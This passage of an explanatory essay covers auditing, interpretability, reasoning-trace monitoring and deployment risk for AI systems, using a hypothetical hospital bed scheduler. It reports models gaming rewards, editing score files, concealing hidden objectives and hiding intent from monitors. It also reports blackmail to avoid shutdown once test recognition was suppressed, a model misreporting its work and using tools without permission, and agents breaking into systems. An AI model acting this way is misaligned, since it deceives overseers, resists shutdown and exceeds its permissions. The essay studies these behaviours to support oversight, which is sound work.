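The model also exploited biases that the second stage had left out, so it had learned something more general than a list of habits. When questioned, it readily explained its behaviour before the third stage but almost never did afterwards. Two unusual prompting methods had revealed information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from the original model, but they hardly ever worked on the replica.

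The researchers then applied a sparse autoencoder trained on the ordinary Llama model. Among the 20 strongest features, one was active where the model exploited a bias, whether by adding pointless decimals, recommending a film or telling people to vote. In the ordinary model, the same feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical subjects, so an auditor who relied on its usual meaning could easily have overlooked it. The researchers already knew what to look for and say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that did not.

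Human auditors cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent instead in *AuditBench*. The researchers gave each of 56 models one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, a secret political loyalty, or writing the expected test answers into a program. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and use one other tool. It then made ten guesses about the model's behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right.

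| Additional tool | Successful audits (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| A helper model writes many passages for the model to continue | 58.0 |
| A helper model has the model write the user's side of a chat | 53.2 |
| A helper model writes many openings for the model's replies | 51.6 |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3 |

The best tools relied on prompts and needed no access to activations. Tools that read or changed activations helped with one group of models, raising the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. These models had been trained on documents to acquire their behaviour, and then trained to conceal it by imitating evasive answers. On models that had also been penalised for confessing, tools that used activations did slightly worse on average than no tool at all.

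Part of the problem was the investigator agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. For the models that wrote expected answers into their programs, a sparse autoencoder gave a strong hint by highlighting features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these. A better investigator might get more from the same tools, so the ranking partly reflects the agent's ability.

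Internal access may matter more when a model deliberately does worse than it can. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier audit in which teams that could only prompt the models could not identify the ones that did this. All the models in *AuditBench* learned their behaviour through narrow fine-tuning, which may leave clearer internal traces than a fault that develops over a long period of training.

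### Words a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues developed another way to read activations, which expresses them as words. Their Jacobian lens estimates which words the activations at one layer tend to make the model say, either immediately or later. It does this in three steps:

1. Over 1,000 texts, measure how a small change in the activations at this layer changes those at the final layer, for the same token and all later ones. The average is a table of numbers, *J*.
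2. Multiply new activations by *J* to estimate their typical effect on the final layer.
3. Apply the model's own final step, *W*, which turns final-layer activations into a score for each word.

*word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))*

The function *norm* rescales the numbers, and *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities. The averaging in the first step picks out words that the model is generally ready to output, including many that it never outputs in the text at hand.

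In a test before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model had to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that held the score. As it wrote the false values, "manipulation" was among the lens's top words. In Marks and colleagues' model with a hidden objective, "reward" and "bias" appeared even when the model was asked to multiply 17 by 23. Neither word appeared in a comparison model. However, the researchers knew which two words to count, whereas an auditor would have had to notice them among about 25 words at each of many layers.

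Gurnee and colleagues also studied the model from Anthropic's 2025 experiment in which learned reward hacking spread to other misconduct. On 40 ordinary coding requests, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" ranked highly at the start of its replies, but not in the comparison model. These words were already present before reinforcement learning, when the model had only been trained on documents about reward hacks, so at that stage they may have reflected those documents more than how the model was disposed to behave. Reinforcement learning strengthened the signal, and later safety training weakened it without removing it.

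The researchers also used the lens to test whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test. They put Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional situation in which it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. It did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, and "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens. When the researchers ablated the directions for words like these, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%). Some of its good behaviour therefore depended on recognising the test, which a tester who saw only the runs without ablation could not have known.

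The lens can only display concepts that have a one-token name, and it does not show how they are related. For example, "patient", "bed" and "false" could describe a false booking or the discovery of one. Gurnee and colleagues also say that they cannot interpret some readouts, and that a well-practised form of misconduct might never appear in the lens.

### What a reasoning trace can and cannot reveal

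Anyone can read a reasoning trace without special tools. Traces can reveal gaming because a model has a fixed amount of computation for each token, so in a long task it often has to write down intermediate results to use them later. When it does, a cheat that takes several steps will leave some of its plan in the text. In an experiment by Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B had access to a function that returned the solution, but it was not supposed to use that function. After 23 failed attempts, it wrote, "Since I'm required to create solution, but I can't, I might cheat".

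However, a trace may not show the real cause of an answer. Training usually rewards the answer without checking whether the explanation is accurate. The model can also do short pieces of reasoning within its layers without writing them down.

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, then started its reply with the option it had rejected. In 88% of cases, the model argued for that option. Because the researchers had made the choice, the model's arguments could not have caused it. When they inserted a factual error or an obviously wrong choice for someone else, the model defended it only 3% of the time. A written justification is therefore more reliable when the answer can be checked than when it is a matter of preference.

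Estimates of how much traces leave out depend on the method. Thaman counted the exploits that came with an explicit rationale, while Beigi and colleagues compared what their model wrote while solving problems with its answers to later questions about the solutions. About 32.7% of the understanding of exploits that the model showed under questioning was missing from its traces. This figure may overstate concealment, because a question can prompt a model to infer something it had not inferred while writing the program.

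The reasoning traces in that experiment also became more accurate about hacks as training went on. When the model discussed a fixed set of hacks, the share of its reasoning that described them as correct solutions fell from 82% at step 40 to 14% at step 200, while the share that described them as wrong rose from 11% to 74%. The early errors were probably mistakes more than lies, since the model was still learning to tell a solution from a trick. A monitor looking for admissions of cheating would have missed most of these early cases.

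OpenAI reports in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the model's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of its predecessors (quoted in The Stack, *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*).

### How much weight this evidence can bear

Many researchers treat internal signals and traces as useful but partial evidence. Wilhelm and colleagues present their monitor as a complement to checking outputs, and Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as a possible screening tool. OpenAI calls preserving the ability to monitor traces a core goal of its research. The argument for this view is that an alarm gives people something to check. If a trace contains a plan to edit the tests, a developer can look at the files, and what they find there doesn't depend on whether traces are reliable in general.

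The opposing view is that evidence which training can degrade should carry little weight in an argument that a model is safe. OpenAI's 2025 experiment supports this view, because penalties on traces taught a model to hide its intent. In *AuditBench*, averaged over the tools, audits succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The groups differed in how they had learned their behaviour and how they had learned to conceal it.

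Training can also change activations. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections whenever someone interrupted it with a question. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" then became more prominent in the lens even when nobody interrupted. In this case the behaviour also improved. On a test of honesty about fabricated software bugs, the average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, and ablating the new words brought it back to 0.22. But if training can change both the readout and the behaviour, it might also change the readout alone.

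The disagreement is mostly about what to conclude when a monitor finds nothing. Suppose that 10% of models game their rewards, and that a monitor flags 80% of those models and 5% of the others. A model that isn't flagged then has a 2.3% chance of gaming its rewards. If training reduces the monitor's detection rate to 30%, that chance rises to 7.6%, only slightly below the 10% before monitoring. The share of models flagged also falls from 12.5% to 7.5%, which a developer could mistake for progress. A flag is still informative in this second case, because it raises the chance that a model games its rewards from 10% to 40%.

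Finding no faults therefore counts as evidence only if the developer knows the current detection rate. The developer can estimate this rate by planting faults in a copy of the latest version, but the estimate will be too high if natural faults are harder to find. In a revision to the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI similarly acknowledges that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. On the stricter view, a safety argument would rest on things that training the model cannot alter, such as whether the bed scheduler has permission to write to the records that determine its score.

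## Deciding whether to deploy

Tests, readable models and monitors give a hospital evidence about its bed scheduler, but someone still has to decide whether to switch it on. That person needs to estimate the risk, which depends on how many mistakes will reach patients and how severe those mistakes will be.

### A worked estimate

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the scheduler will make 100,000 assignments. Of these, 2% are out of range. The model fails on 30% of the out-of-range cases and on 0.5% of the rest, and bed managers catch 60% of the failures. The number that get through is:

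*N × (q × a + (1 − q) × b) × (1 − c)*

Here *N* is the number of assignments, *q* is the share that are out of range, *a* and *b* are the failure rates on out-of-range and ordinary cases, and *c* is the share of failures that reviewers catch. The 2,000 out-of-range cases produce 600 failures and the 98,000 ordinary ones produce 490. Reviewers miss 436 of these 1,090 failures.

| Change | Failures | Failures that get through |
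|---|---|---|
| None | 1,090 | 436 |
| Out-of-range share falls to 1% | 795 | 318 |
| Reviewers catch 80% | 1,090 | 218 |
| Both | 795 | 159 |

With these numbers, better review prevents more harm than halving the out-of-range share. It also takes more staff time, because managers have to correct 872 assignments instead of 654.

Reward hacking links model quality and transparency, which the formula treats as separate factors that the hospital could improve one at a time. The link arises because the catch rate depends on what kinds of failure the model produces. Suppose the scheduler also produces 200 gamed results, such as bookings for beds that are still occupied. These look right on the screen, so reviewers catch only 10% of them and miss the other 180. The total number of failures rises by 18%, but the number that get through rises by 41%, from 436 to 616.

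Further training could reduce total failures while doing little for patients. If it removed 500 of the visible failures but introduced the 200 gamed ones, total failures would fall by 28%, from 1,090 to 790. The number that get through would fall by only 5%, from 436 to 416.

The hospital will probably know the out-of-range share least well. If it is 4% instead of 2%, 672 failures get through even without any gaming. Running the scheduler for a few months while staff still assign the beds would give a better estimate, though those months might not include an outbreak. The hospital should also count severe failures separately, because failing to give a patient the heart monitoring they need is far worse than making a patient wait an extra hour for a bed by the window.

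An estimate does not determine how many failures are acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) follows the usual order of risk-management standards, in which an organisation sets its criteria while planning, before it identifies or analyses particular risks. A hospital that sets its limit after seeing the estimate can easily choose one that the scheduler already meets. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (Steimers and Schneider) lists considerations for setting the limit, including the extent of the damage, the benefit, the cost, and whether people accept the risk voluntarily, which patients in a corridor have not done. But if bed managers working without the scheduler leave 900 bad assignments uncorrected, 616 would be an improvement, provided the new mistakes are no more serious than the old ones.

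### What testing can show

The failure rates in such an estimate come from tests, and even a perfect test result leaves room for failures. If a model fails with probability *p*, its chance of passing *n* independent trials is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. The 95% upper limit on *p* after a perfect result is the value that makes this chance 5%:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n*

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.1%. At that rate, 100,000 assignments would include about 100 failures. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

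The trials also have to be independent. If the hospital tests 100 variations of each of 30 patients' records, and the model's mistakes depend mainly on the patient, the test provides little more evidence than 30 independent trials would. The limit is then nearly 10%.

The limit applies only to situations like those in the test. Suppose all 3,000 test cases are ordinary, but 2% of the cases in use are out of range and the model fails on 30% of those. These failures alone are 0.6% of all uses, six times the limit, and testing more ordinary cases will never reveal them. A random sample of 3,000 cases from real use would include about 60 out-of-range cases, and the model would fail on about 18 of them.

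Finally, the model has to behave the same way in use as it does in testing. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail only after researchers suppressed its recognition that the scenario was fictional. Adding trials does not help if the model recognises them all as tests.

An agent is more likely to take an unwanted action at some point in a longer task. If it has a 0.1% chance of doing so at each step, independently of the other steps, it has a 1% chance of at least one unwanted action in a ten-step task and a 63% chance in a 1,000-step task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff observed new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not detected, and OpenAI paused access.

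OpenAI concluded that evaluations should match real use in the mix and length of tasks. It built new evaluations from the failures it had seen, and found that improving the model's results on them also made its behaviour safer in use. This is good evidence that the new evaluations reflected safety in real use, though evaluations built from past incidents may still miss new kinds of failure.

A bad test result is easier to act on than a good one, because a single confirmed failure proves that the failure can happen. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model did worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was not always honest about what it had or had not done, and it sometimes went ahead without asking permission, using outside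 tools even where this might be unsafe. OpenAI could decide against the release without knowing how often these failures would occur among customers.

### Four engineering responses

Testing will miss some failures, so engineers also try to limit the harm those failures cause. Steimers and Schneider adapt four responses from machine safety to learned models.

Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of controlling it. Besides recommending simple models, Steimers and Schneider give an example of restating the task. A robot arm that works beside people must not grab them, but it is hard for a machine to recognise a person in every posture and kind of clothing. Developers can instead allow the arm to grip only certain workpieces, which they can specify completely. The hospital could similarly let its scheduler choose only from beds that a separate system has confirmed to be empty.

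Safety margins allow for uncertainty about where failure begins. Engineers load a beam far below its breaking point because they know that point only roughly. Staff need an estimate of a learned model's uncertainty so that they can separate reliable decisions from doubtful ones. If the scheduler predicts 12 free beds and is usually wrong by no more than two, the hospital might promise only eight. This margin covers ordinary errors but not an error of ten beds during an outbreak.

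A system fails safely if it stops without causing harm when it can no longer work reliably. If a model's answer is uncertain, the system can send it to a person to check, and the robot arm has to move to a safe position until the check is done. Stopping is not always safe. If the scheduler freezes while patients are waiting, staff need a manual procedure and enough practice to use it.

Protective measures range from physical guards to quality-assurance processes in development. They include a supervising function that takes over when it detects danger, and an independent system that checks whether a model's reward is justified. A person can also supervise the system, but Steimers and Schneider warn that people may react slowly or misunderstand the situation.

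The table matches these responses to the three failures. The matches are inferred from how each response works and do not come from Steimers and Schneider.

| Response | Out-of-range behaviour | Suboptimal solution | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | Limits the situations and actions involved | Helps people spot a poor rule, if they can read the model | Removes the means, such as access to the records that determine the reward |
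| Safety margins | Cover small departures from the training data | Cover a shortfall of known size | Do little, because a gamed result can look certain |
| Safe failure | Works if the system detects the unfamiliar input | Does little, because the situation is familiar | Does little, for the same reason |
| Protective measures | Block some harmful actions whatever the input | Include repeated training and comparison with other methods | Include a separate measure of the true objective |

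The two responses that depend on uncertainty deal mainly with out-of-range behaviour. If a scheduler has learned to enter false bookings, there is no reason to expect its uncertainty to be high when it enters them. The six idle surgical beds would not trigger an alarm either, and the hospital would notice them only by comparing the scheduler with a better method.

Steimers and Schneider point out that exploration during training can be dangerous in software that controls a real process, as well as in robots. The scheduler should therefore explore in its simulator and not on the wards.

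### Combining three safeguards

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes one way to combine several of these ideas in a single learned system. It has three parts:

1. For one particular task, people give feedback on what an agent does. A reward model learns from this feedback, and the agent learns to earn that reward.
2. The agent also learns to halt when a situation differs too much from those in its training.
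3. People use transparency tools to examine the reward model and the agent, and their findings become further feedback.

If an agent has a narrow task and halts on unfamiliar inputs, its reward model has to be correct in fewer situations, namely those the agent judges to be familiar. If the agent mistakes a new situation for a familiar one, it carries on, and the reward model may also be wrong there. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs still make this mistake often, especially with inputs that closely resemble the training data.

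Hubinger considers it very hard to determine whether the combination would produce the right reward. The answer depends on how good the feedback is, how hard it is to detect unfamiliar situations, and whether the agent can trick people into thinking it is doing well. In some of his other proposals, a model helps people inspect its successor, but here people inspect the model without that help. The restriction to one task also seriously limits usefulness, although it would hardly matter for a bed scheduler.

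Hubinger doubts that inspecting a finished model would catch one that is trying to deceive its inspectors. He thinks developers would probably have to build the checks into training, so that deception never develops. But when OpenAI later penalised incriminating reasoning traces during training, its model learned to hide its intent. This result does not refute Hubinger's proposal, because his tools would examine the inside of a network and not only its written reasoning. It does give developers a reason to keep at least one source of evidence out of training, so that they can check whether the others still work.

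### Standards and law

International standards address many of these issues but seldom set limits on them. ISO/IEC 23894 (2023), for example, is voluntary guidance on managing risk from AI. Its annexes list training data quality, transparency and robustness among the objectives an organisation should consider, but the organisation decides how much risk is acceptable.

When Steimers and Schneider wrote in 2022, no regulation explained how functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly, should apply to AI. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) now covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. It is a technical report, so it describes methods but sets no requirements. A conventional safety function suits the bed scheduler because ordinary code can block a double booking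 whatever the model does.

According to Ziosi and colleagues, ISO/IEC 23894 and similar standards mainly address narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks. An early step in risk management is defining the system's intended use. The hospital can do this for its scheduler in a sentence, but the developer of a general-purpose language model cannot list everything customers will ask it to do. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that emerging safety practices for the most capable models often depart from established risk management and may undermine it.

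The EU AI Act imposes legal duties on the providers of systems it classes as high-risk. Three of its articles cover data, transparency and robustness.

| Article | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 10, on data | Training, validation and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose |
| 13, on transparency | A system clear enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output, with instructions that state its accuracy, its limitations and known circumstances that create risk |
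| 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | An appropriate and consistent level of all three throughout the system's life, including resilience to errors and to attacks such as poisoned training data |

Article 10 would require the scheduler's developers to look for gaps such as the missing outbreaks. Article 13 would entitle the hospital, but not a patient, to much of the information in the estimate above. None of Articles 10, 13 and 15 mentions reward hacking. A false booking would probably count as poor accuracy under Article 15, but only if someone measured accuracy against where patients actually were.

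These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by their use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already under EU safety law, such as lifts. The listed uses include triaging emergency patients, so the hospital would have to check whether its scheduler does that.

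General-purpose models come under separate rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company assesses and reduces severe risks under the EU AI Act and California's law on frontier models. It applies to covered models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to internal use, where the concern is that a model could evade human oversight.

### What developers disclose

A hospital that buys a system built on someone else's model depends on what the model's developer publishes. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers compile, scores large developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models and practices. In its December 2025 edition, the average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used in training, and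 how people used their models after release.

The researchers had changed both the questions and the group of companies since 2024, so part of the fall may not reflect greater secrecy. The gap between IBM and the lowest scorers is more informative, because it shows that a company can disclose far more than most do. A high score does not indicate how safe a model is, since a developer could earn points for accurately describing poor training data.

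Without details of the training data, the hospital has to test the system to find out which of its patients are out of range. It also needs information in a form its staff can use. Steimers and Schneider distinguish users, who need to know a system's purpose and limits, from experts such as testers and certifiers, who need to know how it works. They warn that too much information can confuse people, so one page on known weaknesses may help a nurse more than the full technical file.

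### Safety cases

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, propose that developers write safety cases, which are already common in aviation and nuclear power. A safety case is a step-by-step argument, with evidence for each step, that the risk of using a system in a particular setting is acceptably low. Without that argument, a collection of test results and documents does not explain why the system is safe enough. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case in much the same way. Because the setting is part of the claim, a case for one hospital does not automatically hold for another.

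The bed scheduler's safety case might claim that fewer than 500 failures in 100,000 assignments will get through. It would need support for four premises:

| Premise | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| At most 2% of cases are out of range | Several months of running alongside the staff |
| The model fails on at most 30% of those and 0.5% of the rest | Separate tests on each kind of case |
| Bed managers catch at least 60% of failures | An exercise with planted errors |
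| The scheduler does not game its reward | A comparison of its bookings with bed sensors |

If all four premises hold, at most 436 failures get through and the claim is true. If only the fourth is wrong, and the scheduler produces 200 gamed results, 616 failures get through and the claim is false. Writing the argument out this way lets a reviewer see which missing piece of evidence would overturn it. It also discourages overconfidence. If the hospital is 90% sure of each premise, and its doubts are independent, it can be only 66% sure that all four hold.

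In September 2026, two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI proposed extending this approach to training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" and accepts that one for an AI model will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that developers have not met before.

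The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes the technical guidelines. To reduce reward hacking, people and agents would clean the training tasks, and graders would penalise attempts to exploit them. Automated graders would not see the model's reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to disguise it. Developers would measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds that block further progress. They would use versions of the model still in training to attack their own isolated environments, and store records of the agents' activity where nobody can alter them. A live monitor would alert a person on call and pause a run before harm occurs.

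The guidelines, as thezvi summarises them, would also have staff write down objections and imagine in advance how a run could fail, and would require the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist to approve the run. thezvi would also give the board and technical staff a veto. He calls the list good but doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about relying on a list of known risks, because a model might fail in a way that no item covers. He also wants OpenAI to count attempted misconduct as an incident even when a safeguard stops it, which would give developers evidence about the model before anyone is harmed.

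These first guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not internal or public use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a process for all three stages. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. During research, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, and it now trains frontier models without live internet access. As a model gains wider access, OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour and on controls in the surrounding system. This order makes sense because misjudging a model does less damage while the model has access to very little.

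### Whose evidence

The main objection to safety cases of this kind is that the developer chooses the tests, runs them and writes the argument. It may also lose money if it concludes the model is not ready. Even an honest developer can overlook evidence against its own case, and an outsider cannot tell what was left out.

In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) assess its models and safeguards from within the company. It says their work complements its safety cases. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors' access is very narrow. Only two of the four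 appear to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but Apollo described the restriction in its own announcement.

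The terms for Apollo show how much such an assessment could add. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six will spend four months testing four claims:

- training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions;
- strong tests do not bring out such behaviour;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

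The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because finding no attempts means little if the monitors could not have detected them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal, so readers would know that evidence is missing but not what it is.

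thezvi considers the four organisations credible and the work valuable, but regards the access as well short of what Altman promised. That seems a fair assessment. Outside researchers who can run their own tests on unreleased models are a real check on the developer's evidence, even if they cannot see everything. What they lack is authority. British nuclear operators also write their own safety cases, but they need permission from a regulator that can refuse it.

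A customer can gather some of the evidence itself. The hospital could have its bed managers review a set of assignments containing 50 planted errors. If they caught 30, the best estimate of their catch rate would be 60%, with a 95% range of roughly 46% to 74%. About 280 to 590 of the 1,090 failures in the original estimate would then get through, so the hospital would need a larger exercise before it could claim that fewer than 500 would.
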